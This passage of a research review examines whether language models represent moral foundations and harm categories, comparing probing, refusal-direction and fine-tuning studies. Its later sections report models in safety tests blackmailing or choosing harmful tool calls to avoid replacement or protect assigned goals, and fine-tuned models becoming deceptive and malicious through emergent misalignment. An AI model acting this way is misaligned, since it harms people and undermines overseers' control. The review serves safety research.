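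Yu and colleagues built a vector for each foundation from about 200 one-sentence vignettes, contrasting them with vignettes about social conventions. They then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each vector. The models agreed with people in the sense that posts people had labelled with a foundation generally scored higher on its vector than control posts did. The separation was modest. In the typical model before assistant training, a random post about authority outscored a random control post 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty did so 56% of the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each foundation.

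This result shows only that models can distinguish moral posts from others. To find out how models arrange the foundations, Yu and colleagues measured how well a vector contrasting two foundations separates the posts labelled with each. They found no division into individualizing and binding foundations here either. Loyalty and authority were very close in all 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Sanctity, which that division groups with loyalty and authority, stood apart in 12. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, loyalty was 0.07 standard deviations from authority, and sanctity was 0.82 from it.

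| | Reblitz-Richardson | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three from the OLMo family | 14 from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families |
| Measure of closeness | Angle between directions | How poorly a vector separates labelled Reddit posts |
| Individualizing and binding groups | No evidence | No evidence |
| Loyalty and authority | Closest pair at layer 7 | Nearly merged in every model |
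| Care and sanctity | Often in the same cluster | Each mostly apart from the other foundations |

The studies therefore conflict much less than the claim of human-like separation suggests. That claim concerns whether a model distinguishes the foundations, and Reblitz-Richardson's accurate probes support it too. The studies disagree about how the foundations are grouped, but mainly for care and sanctity, where Reblitz-Richardson's evidence is weak. They also use different measures, which could explain that disagreement. Two foundations' directions can be similar because both point away from neutral text, even if another vector easily separates the foundations.

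The missing division isn't strong evidence that models differ from people. Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which the foundations didn't consistently form two groups and the relations among them varied considerably across societies. Neither study measured how people would arrange the same texts. Yu and colleagues suggest that training may have brought fairness, loyalty and authority closer together by rewarding compliance. Training as an assistant can't be the whole explanation, because loyalty and authority were already close in the models that hadn't had it.

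Both studies also supplied the categories, which is a more basic limitation. Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the 7B model's activations for the moral sentences without using the foundation labels. The clusters' agreement with the foundations was at most 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Probes can find the foundations in the activations, but the foundations aren't the main way the activations differ, so someone looking for the model's own moral categories by clustering would not have found them.

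Yu and colleagues made some progress towards finding narrower categories with sparse autoencoders. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, features close to the care vector included some for physical suffering and some for emotional distress, which look like two kinds of concern about harm. But GPT-5.1 wrote the feature descriptions, which people then checked, and some of the moral labels are applied loosely. In a Qwen model, for example, a feature for descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food is labelled "care".

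### Dilemmas as concepts with two parents

A conflict between two moral foundations is a natural candidate for a concept with two parents. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. For each pair, a probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

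The study then measured how much of each dilemma's direction lies in the plane formed by its two foundations:

S = |projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane|².

S is 1 if the dilemma's direction is a combination of its two foundations' directions and 0 if it is perpendicular to both. S averaged 0.118 at the best layer for each pair, compared with 0.044 for planes formed by foundations not involved in the dilemma. If a dilemma is equally close to both of its foundations, a score of 0.118 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.27 with each. A dilemma about care and authority is therefore about as close to care as the other foundations are to care. The two foundations usually contributed about equally. Dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar directions than those that didn't (a mean cosine of 0.273 versus 0.196 at layer 13).

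These results suggest that the model represents which foundations a dilemma involves. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% of the direction as a representation of moral conflict, but the study doesn't isolate conflict from other differences. The dilemmas are short narratives, while the sentences about single foundations are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style probably explains why the two clustered separately. Sampling noise also contributes to the 88%, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. Comparing the dilemmas with narratives of the same style that involve one foundation and no conflict would show how much of the 88% is related to dilemmas.

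## How models group harms

Safety taxonomies divide harm into categories such as hate, violence and fraud. A model could have a single concept that covers all of these, a separate concept for each, or a hierarchy with broad categories above narrow ones. The concept directions for hate and fraud would have a cosine near 1 if the model had a single concept, and near 0 if it had separate ones. In a hierarchy, harms in the same broad category would have higher cosines with one another than with harms in other categories.

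A 2025 study of 55 harms found nearly everything along one direction, while a 2026 study of refusals found many distinct directions that fall into two groups. The results conflict less than they appear to, because much of the variety in the refusal study comes from requests that aren't harmful.

### What human categories separate

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audits 17 safety taxonomies, and their definitions of self-harm differ. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Microsoft's Azure filter covers language related to physically hurting oneself. Read literally, Azure's definition includes a message of support to someone who self-harms, while Llama Guard's does not. OpenAI's filter has one category for promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm and a narrower one that includes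 instructions.

Azure defines its self-harm category by subject, while Llama Guard's definition depends on whether a text encourages self-harm, for example. A probe that detects every mention of self-harm would fit Azure's category well, but it would give little evidence of whether the model recognises encouragement. Testing for that requires harmful and harmless texts on the same subject.

Published schemes also divide harms at different levels of detail. *DANGERLENS* (2026) merges the categories of earlier benchmarks into eight, including economic wrongdoing, privacy abuse and exploitation. It groups finer categories by how the harm is done or by who or what is threatened. Blackmail could plausibly count as economic wrongdoing because of the demand for money, privacy abuse because of the threat to publish photographs, or exploitation because of the pressure on the victim.

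### Fifty-five harms and one main direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), Shah, Angeline and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe to separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions, and all 55 probes apparently used the same ten.

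The researchers then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions need. A method called singular value decomposition finds the line that captures as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, then the best line perpendicular to it, and so on. If σ₁² is the amount along the first line, σ₂² the amount along the second, and so on, the effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

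The effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the 55 directions were equally long and equally similar, each pair would need a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to produce this result.

The probes also responded to similar words. On a sample of 300 text prompts, nine of the ten highest-scoring words for the weapons probe were also among the top ten for the data theft probe, although the two probes came from different layers. The shared words included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which have no obvious connection to either harm.

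Another of Shah and colleagues' tests gives evidence against the simplest reading, that the model has one concept of harm. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. If the first direction had held all the information about harm, the new probes should have done no better than chance, but their average accuracy was about 0.87, compared with about 0.90 for the original probes. The new directions were also similar to one another, with at least 84% of their squared length along a single line in every layer.

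So at least two perpendicular directions separate these harmful prompts from the Alpaca ones. This isn't evidence of 55 separate concepts, because no probe had to distinguish one harm from another.

The accuracies may also be too high. Each probe had 20 prompts, and Shah and colleagues held out a tenth of the data for testing, which would be only two prompts. Two prompts can't produce accuracies as fine-grained as those reported, so the researchers apparently held out individual tokens rather than whole prompts. A probe could then do well by recognising prompts it had seen in training. When the researchers combined all 55 probes and tested them on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets, the average accuracy was only 0.65.

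The directions also showed no sign of a hierarchy. Shah and colleagues clustered them and compared the clusters with the dataset's own broader categories, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index averaged 0.0003 over 32 layers, with a maximum of 0.072. Sampling noise could have hidden the groups, since there were only ten prompts per harm. The large shared component can't have hidden them by itself, because a component identical in every vector doesn't affect the distances between them.

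### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of requests that a model might turn down. Six of its 11 categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. A seventh comes from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. The other four contain requests that the model can't fulfil or understand, such as incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, requests for unsupported media, and questions that treat the model as a person.

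For each category, they averaged the activations for 32 prompts that the model should decline and subtracted the average for 32 harmless prompts. They read the activations at a token just before the model's response. The paper describes the cosines between the resulting directions as typically 0.4 to 0.6, but only 18 of the 55 pairs in its full table for Gemma-2-9B-IT fall in that range. Another 26 are higher and 11 are lower. Sorting the pairs by type gives a clearer picture:

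| Pair of directions | Number of pairs | Mean cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the safety group, including XSTest | 21 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both about incapacity or missing information | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One from each group | 28 | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Hierarchical clustering found the same two groups. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, since repeated estimates of one category's direction had mean cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. (The smallest categories had only about 50 prompts, so samples of 32 had to overlap, which makes those estimates look somewhat more stable than they are.)

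The best comparison with the 55-harm study uses only the four categories from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The cosines between their directions range from 0.73 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.81. That mean is much closer to the study's 0.95 than the 0.55 mean for all 11 categories is. Of the four, hate speech and help with crimes are the closest pair, although safety taxonomies usually separate them. Unqualified advice is the farthest from the others.

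Joad and colleagues checked whether the groups just reflect different topics. A language model labelled the subject of each prompt without seeing its category, and the labels were merged into 18 domains. Every category covered many domains, and politics and law appeared in all 11, so topic alone doesn't explain the geometry.

The source of the prompts may partly explain this grouping. All four categories about incapacity or missing information come from one dataset, CoCoNot. That dataset also has a category of unsafe requests, which clusters with the other safety categories, as expected if meaning matters more than source. But its mean cosine similarity with the other four CoCoNot categories is 0.64, higher than for any other category in the safety group.

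### Shared and category-specific features

Joad and colleagues also compared the categories using sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At layer 20, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of these features, while two random lists would share about 61. They conclude that refusals share a core set of features and also use others specific to one or a few categories.

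However, the overlaps don't follow the two groups. Requests that treat the model as a person share 952 features with unqualified advice but only 834 with requests for unsupported media, which are in the same group as them. Every other category overlaps least with CoCoNot's unsafe requests, even though the direction for those requests has cosines above 0.8 with all four SORRY-Bench categories. This may be because few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 might contain many that are rarely active on any of the prompts. These could be the same for every category. Comparing the top 10 or 50 features would be more informative.

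Some of the highest-ranked features look like narrower harms. GPT-4 described one, found with the hate-speech prompts, as "malicious coercive messages", which is close to blackmail. In a second round of labelling, it changed the description to "Anonymous threats and smears". Other labels changed much more with the data. GPT-4 described one feature as malware and doxxing requests when given prompts about crime, but as requests to translate or transcribe attached media when given prompts from CoCoNot.

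*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) assigned features in a Llama model to harm categories, placing a feature in a category if it was active at all on that category's prompts. Most features fell under "Dangerous or Sensitive Topics", often along with other categories. These assignments agreed with human judgments only 13.42% of the time, so they are poor evidence that the model has either one broad category or several overlapping ones.

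### Why the comparison texts matter

Sharing comparison texts between concepts can make their directions look more alike, as it did for Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts. Suppose two kinds of harm differ from harmless text by a shared offset s of length 3. Each also has its own offset, a or b, of length 1, and all three offsets are perpendicular. The two directions are s + a and s + b, so their cosine is

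(s + a)·(s + b) / (|s + a| |s + b|) = 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9.

If the researcher uses comparison texts that also contain s, subtraction removes s. The directions become a and b, which have a cosine of 0. The model hasn't changed, but its two concepts now look unrelated instead of nearly identical.

The effect on effective rank is just as large. With 55 harms built this way, about 90% of the total squared length would lie along one line, but no line would account for more than 1/55 (1.8%) if the comparison texts contained s.

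If the shared offset is r times as long as each specific one, the cosine is r²/(r² + 1). A cosine of 0.95 implies a shared offset 4.4 times as long as the specific ones. For the four SORRY-Bench categories, whose mean cosine is 0.81, it would be about 2.1 times as long.

The shared offset could reflect harmfulness or a trivial difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every prompt in AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompts do, and so removed final punctuation before fitting any directions. Shah and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a collection of questions, whereas Alpaca consists mainly of instructions, so their shared direction may partly distinguish questions from instructions. Any oddity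 in the ten Alpaca prompts would also affect all 55 probes in the same way.

Different comparison texts therefore answer different questions, as the example of blackmail shows:

| Requests for help with blackmail compared with | What the direction can contain |
|---|---|
| General instructions, such as requests for recipes | Writing style, conflict between people, harm in general, and what is specific to blackmail |
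| Requests for a firm but honest letter to the same colleague | Harm in general and what is specific to blackmail |
| Requests for help with kidnapping, fraud and other harms | What is specific to blackmail |

Testing whether all harms have something in common requires harmless texts that match the harmful ones in topic and style, like the matched pairs in Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral foundations. Comparing harms with each other is better for finding their differences, but it removes any general concept of harm, so it can't show whether they share a parent category.

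The choice of comparison texts can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because Joad and colleagues also used the same pool of harmless prompts, from a dataset called WildGuardMix, for ten of their 11 categories. The exception was XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble its unsafe ones. Its direction has a mean cosine of 0.38 with the others, compared with 0.59 among the other ten. The closer match between its harmless and unsafe prompts could explain the lower figure, but XSTest's harmful prompts also differ from those in the other categories.

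The studies also measured different things. Shah and colleagues trained probes on the output of the model's attention layers at every token of the prompt. Joad and colleagues subtracted averages at a single token, where the model may already be preparing a particular kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues' study might therefore show how the model groups its reasons for refusing, which may differ from how it groups harms.

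### Different directions that detect the same prompts

Changing the extraction method can change a direction almost completely without making it worse at detecting harm. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, in 12 small models from four families. With the best method, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one about 98% of the time. The directions also worked on two other collections of harmful requests and on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

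For the four models trained to follow instructions, Llorente-Saguer reduced the activations for each prompt to a single vector in two ways. Max-pooling takes the highest value of each number across the prompt's tokens. Last-token extraction uses only the final token, after the markers that cue the model's response. At the same layer, the directions from the two methods were about 73° apart on average (a cosine of 0.3). Even so, the max-pooled direction ranked prompts correctly 98% of the time on last-token activations, and the last-token direction did so 94% of the time on max-pooled activations.

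Two nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same prompts if harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in more than one way. For example, max-pooling could pick up a dangerous word anywhere in the request, while the last token could reflect how likely the model is to refuse. A low cosine between two harm directions therefore doesn't prove that the model applies the two concepts to different texts. Cosines from different extraction methods aren't comparable, which is another reason to give little weight to the gap between 0.95 and 0.81.

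Llorente-Saguer also repeated the removal test, and the result looks like the opposite of what Shah and colleagues found. After removing the original direction, newly fitted directions ranked prompts correctly only 60% of the time with max-pooling and 78% with last-token extraction (chance is 50%).

The studies may conflict mostly because they removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation. On the prompts used for fitting, the two groups then have the same average, so a new direction can use only differences in how they are spread and will almost inevitably perform poorly. Shah and colleagues removed a probe's direction, which need not match the difference in averages. If the two had a cosine of 0.7, about what Reblitz-Richardson found for moral foundations, removing the probe's direction would leave 71% of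 the length of the difference in averages, which a new probe could use. Neither test shows how many concepts of harm a model has.

A more useful test would check which prompts each probe flags. If a coercion probe flagged nearly all the blackmail prompts, but a blackmail probe flagged few of the coercion prompts, coercion would be the broader concept under the subsumption rule. Shah and colleagues' 55 probes and 550 harmful prompts could be used for this test. But probes trained only against Alpaca might flag almost any harmful prompt, so each probe's training set should also include examples of other harms.

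### Themes within harm categories

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) looked for structure in what models write. The study collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models, covering 15 categories and 57 subcategories, then grouped the outputs by topic and used GPT-5.5 to combine the topics into named themes.

The outputs in a category were specific. For example, those about financial scams resembled known types of fraud, and those about malicious software reflected the stages of an attack. Models differed in which kinds of harm had the most severe outputs, and in their style within a category.

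These themes are plausible narrower terms, but they don't test the categories above them. Ma and colleagues chose the categories in advance from safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks, then had the models write text for each. They also pushed the models to vary their output, which would encourage distinct themes in any category. None of the 57 subcategory names mentions blackmail or extortion, so any examples of either would have to appear under another heading.

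Researchers could test the boundaries by clustering all the outputs together without their labels and checking whether the 15 categories reappear. The models also made up a category name for each batch of outputs. Those names would be a better starting point than the 57 subcategories for recovering the models' scheme, although the instruction to avoid repeating a name would make the list look more finely divided.

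### Distinctions with support inside models

The distinction between harmful and harmless requests has the strongest support. Directions that separate the two work on datasets they weren't fitted on. They also separate harmful requests from XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain dangerous-sounding words, so they don't merely respond to such words. A large component common to many harms might help explain why training a model on one narrow kind of harm can lead to others.

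Reasonable evidence supports separating harmful requests from those that a model declines because they are unclear or beyond its abilities. The evidence consists of cosine similarities from one 9-billion-parameter model, and the prompts' sources may exaggerate the gap between the two groups. Few harm taxonomies include this distinction, but it matters when interpreting a refusal, since a model may turn down a request about blackmail only because the request was unclear.

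The evidence that the model distinguishes between kinds of harm is weaker. The directions for hate speech, crime and unqualified advice differ by more than repeated estimates of the same direction do, so the model doesn't represent them identically. But the three directions mostly overlap, and the measured size of the remaining differences could change with different comparison texts.

A model may also distinguish the steps by which it causes harm. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels sentences in models' written reasoning, separating those that justify complying with a request from those that carry out the harm. It reports that its categories of behaviour have distinct directions. Safety taxonomies organised by topic do not make this distinction.

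The finer levels of a harm taxonomy have no clear support so far. The clusters in the 55-harm study didn't match the dataset's broader categories, and HarmProfile's themes fall within categories that people supplied. None of these studies tested whether one harm is a kind of another, so they can't show whether a model places blackmail under coercion, theft or dishonesty.

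## Whether the recovered taxonomy predicts behaviour

The practical value of a recovered taxonomy depends on what it predicts about the model's answers, refusals and actions, because a probe may reliably separate hate speech from fraud even when the model handles both the same way.

### Decodable and used

A probe can decode a concept that the model doesn't use, because an activation carries a great deal of information about a text and later layers respond to only some of it. Suppose the direction w separates requests about blackmail from other requests, and a later step decides whether to refuse by computing v·h from the activation h. Moving the activation by an amount c along w gives

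v·(h + cw) = v·h + c(v·w).

If w and v are perpendicular, v·w is 0, and the change has no effect on the refusal however accurate the probe is.

Researchers can run a similar test on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero the weights that contribute a lot to harmful answers but little to ordinary ones, at most about 0.001% of the total. The models then produced far fewer harmful answers, even when they couldn't refuse, but kept most of their ability to recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Recognising harm also depended on largely different weights from producing it. A taxonomy recovered from how a model recognises harm may therefore predict little about what the model writes.

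Removing weights identified using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful output of other kinds, such as hate speech. Orgad and colleagues excluded overlapping cases from these comparisons, such as malware that steals personal data when the other category was privacy violations. The model seems to use some of the same weights for harms that it can tell apart. But those weights may have more to do with answering requests close to the ones a model has learned to refuse than with a general concept of harm. They were much easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models trained to refuse, and removing them also made models refuse more harmless questions about finance.

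### Predictions a taxonomy should make

If a model uses a taxonomy in which blackmail and kidnapping are both kinds of coercion, its mistakes about them should be correlated. A change that makes it refuse more blackmail requests should affect kidnapping requests more than fraud requests. Training it on blackmail should change its answers about kidnapping before its answers about perjury. A model that puts privacy before profit should usually put medical privacy before profit too.

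Shared refusals are weak evidence of a shared category without a control for similar wording. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless request for code that uses the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust. Some larger models refused it, while smaller ones answered. The word "unsafe" could explain the refusals even if the models have no category for cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues also attribute many of Claude 4 Opus's refusals on biology, including one of a study plan for synthetic biology, to a separate safety classifier rather than the model itself.

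### Rankings from conflicts between values

Zhang and colleagues also collected a large set of choices between values, mainly to find gaps in the rules that developers write for models. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had extracted from Claude's conversations, and had three models write a question that puts each pair in conflict. One question sets "task adherence" against "business optimization" by having a user ask for a paragraph, to be presented to a company's board, that promises without caveats that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Each question also had two more versions that leaned towards one value or the other. After discarding failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 questions.

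Twelve models answered them. For each value in a question, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and matched the twelve answers to it. Disagreement on a question was

D = max(SD of the 12 scores for value 1, SD of the 12 scores for value 2),

where SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues kept the questions with D of at least 1.5, which guarantees that some pair of models differs by 3 points or more. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960.

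*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, an Alignment Forum post by a researcher who signs as Tim, turned these answers into a ranking of values for each model. Each question became a contest between its two values. The post uses a Bradley–Terry model, the method behind chess ratings, which gives each value a strength θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)),

with an extra term for questions that lean towards one side. Tim repeatedly fitted the strengths to a random 90% of the questions and predicted the rest. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%.

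A ranking can score well on this test without capturing much structure, because some of the "values" are vices that make many contests easy to predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranks "ethical negligence" and "manipulation" near the bottom. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, so its exact position is uncertain. Claude's and Grok's rankings are negatively correlated, but this probably overstates how opposed they are, because Zhang and colleagues removed the questions on which models agree.

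Tim then checked the rankings in longer conversations. An AI auditor, run with Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, talked to four models and scored how strongly each expressed the two values in a pair. The test covered 20 pairs, chosen because the rankings predicted strong preferences, with four conversations for each pair. In all four models, the higher-ranked value scored higher more often than chance. The link between rankings and behaviour was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, possibly because its preferences are milder. Its strengths for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 1.73, which implies an 85% chance of favouring the first, while Grok-4's differ by 7.10, which implies over 99.9%. The rankings predicted the differences between some pairs of models but not others.

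The rankings were little help in predicting refusals. Tim wrote ten borderline requests and reworded them to include values that a model ranks highly, but the rewording had no overall effect. In a second set of requests, written by Claude, Grok-4 accepted more of the reworded versions (p = 0.02), but with four models and two sets of requests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Tim suggests that training instils something like hard rules, which override other values.

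The test may also have been too weak. Grok-4 ranks "academic excellence" highly, so one version of a request for sexist remarks about drivers adds a boast about a calculus exam. But complying wouldn't promote academic excellence, so a strong preference for that value gives the model no reason to comply.

These data could help test a taxonomy, although a ranking is not itself a taxonomy. If a model treats patient autonomy and learner autonomy as kinds of one value, their strengths should be closer than those of unrelated values, and the outcomes of contests involving one should help predict the outcomes of contests involving the other. Neither study reports this comparison.

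### Conflicts between an assigned goal and a harm

In some safety tests, models with an assigned goal have resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this kind of behaviour in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each, the model must either cause the harm or lose the goal.

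The shortest version states both options and asks for a one-letter answer. The model computes a raw score z for each letter, and its preference is

d = z(harm) − z(refusal),

so the probability of choosing the harm is 1/(1 + e^−d). In separate questions, the researchers asked which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to each set of answers. They then predicted the preferences with

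d ≈ α + β_G × (importance of the goal) − β_H × (severity of the harm).

On conflicts left out of the fitting, importance and severity together explained 55.8% of the variance in d, compared with 23.4% for importance alone and 30.2% for severity alone. Comparisons that never mentioned a conflict therefore predicted a good part of how the model would resolve conflicts.

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether categories of harm improve the prediction. Once severity was known, a harm's category added little. Adding categories raised the explained variance only to 59.0%, while giving every goal and every harm its own adjustment raised it to 81.0%. The researchers chose these categories themselves, so a taxonomy recovered from the model might predict better.

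Next, they inserted an answer letter into the transcript and asked the model to act on it by calling one of two tools. The model called the harmful tool 98.1% of the time when the letter stood for the harmful option and 3.4% of the time when it stood for refusal. The tools offered the same choice again immediately after the answer, which makes this result less impressive.

They embedded 94 of the conflicts in more realistic settings, and the rate of harmful choices varied enormously:

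| Presentation | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Fictional scenario, one-letter answer | 37.5% |
| Same scenario, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Same scenario, answer by tool call | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the choice spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox with the relevant messages open, but the harmful option unstated | 25.4% |
| Mailbox in which the model must find the messages | 2.8% |

The first figure comes from the model's probabilities and the others from sampled responses.

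Preferences in the short prompt predicted the order of the conflicts in the fictional scenarios fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but not the probabilities. The fitted line was

d(scenario) = −7.53 + 1.10 × d(short prompt).

If the model is evenly split on a conflict in the short prompt, it would have only about a 0.05% chance of giving a harmful answer in the scenario. Short prompts can help find the riskiest conflicts, but they can't show how often the model will cause harm.

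In the last row, the model did the harm in 2.8% of runs and neither did it nor declined to do it in 84%, so the low rate of harm doesn't mean that it usually refused. Among the runs where it did one or the other, about 18% were harmful. The labels came from an automatic judge and are imperfect; one of the researchers checked 30 runs and agreed with the judge on 25.

### Narrow fine-tuning as an experiment on grouping

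A more direct test is to fine-tune a model, which means briefly training it further on a small dataset, on one kind of bad output and see which other kinds appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests and answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

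Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and produced it with wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice didn't cause it. When they mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared with as little as 25% bad answers for health advice, but only at 75% for code. They also cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

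To find out which harms spread, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test questions on the same topic as the training data. Their measure is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

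Averaging their results over the eight models gives:

| Behaviour | Δ | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | 21 |
| Hallucination | 0.27 | 19 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | 21 |
| Anti-human statements | 0.23 | 23 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 21 |
| Dangerous content | 0.17 | 16 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.14 | 11 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 5 |

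Deception spreads most as measured by Δ. But the models already deceived in 40% to 70% of the tests before fine-tuning, so the same increase produces a larger Δ than it would from a lower starting rate. In percentage points, five of the behaviours rose by similar amounts. Training on good answers instead had almost no effect on average.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Over all eight behaviours, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, so the model's near-zero Δ doesn't show that it treats these harms as separate.

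One component explained 77.5% of the variation in these results, but this does not by itself show that the models have a single concept of harm. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile, which left mostly differences between models. A model that changes a lot under any training will score high on nearly every behaviour, and that would produce a large common component even if the behaviours had no concept in common. The subtraction also removed the differences between datasets, which are needed to tell whether the effects of training spread to neighbouring behaviours first. Deception and help with weapons departed most from the common pattern. The automatic judges also agreed least with human labels on these two behaviours, so measurement error may be part of the reason.

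Training on wrong answers to maths problems raised deception (Δ = 0.31), and both involve false statements. But some effects had no clear connection to the training data. For example, training on insecure code raised discrimination (Δ = 0.18).

The best evidence that harmful behaviour spreads to neighbours first comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance (1 minus the cosine) between the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts and its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that worked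 best, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

However, a prompt can be close to the training data because it poses a similar task rather than because it involves a similar harm. When Li and colleagues kept the content of their training data but switched its format between advice and code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread readily to new topics within the same task, but much less to new tasks, even on similar topics. A model trained on bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to go wrong on a different kind of medical task. A taxonomy of harms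 would have to predict this spread better than a list of tasks does.

### A shared harm concept or an adopted character

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a general concept of harm, perhaps something like the main direction in the 55-harm study, so every kind of harm becomes more likely. The other is that a model learns many characters from its training text and fine-tuning strengthens one who would give the bad answers in the dataset, so everything else that character would do becomes more likely too.

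Wang and colleagues found evidence that the fine-tuned models adopt a character. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features of GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. A role such as a "bad boy" also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of reasoning models trained to give bad answers.

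Different features controlled different behaviours. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. If this account is right, fine-tuning groups harms by who would commit them. Blackmail would be grouped with anything else a villain does, including acts that are not forms of coercion.

Li and colleagues present evidence against a single harm concept. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for misalignment caused by medical and by financial advice had a mean cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights responsible for harmful answers were different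 from those responsible for emergent misalignment. The weights responsible for emergent misalignment often carried over between medical, financial and sports training, but all three datasets consist of advice, so their shared format could explain this.

Li and colleagues also argue against the character explanation. They instructed ordinary models to be evil and found no consistent link between a prompt's distance from the training data and how harmful the answers were. The correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't switch a model completely to an evil character. But a character that appears more strongly when a prompt resembles the training data would fit both their results and those of Wang and colleagues.

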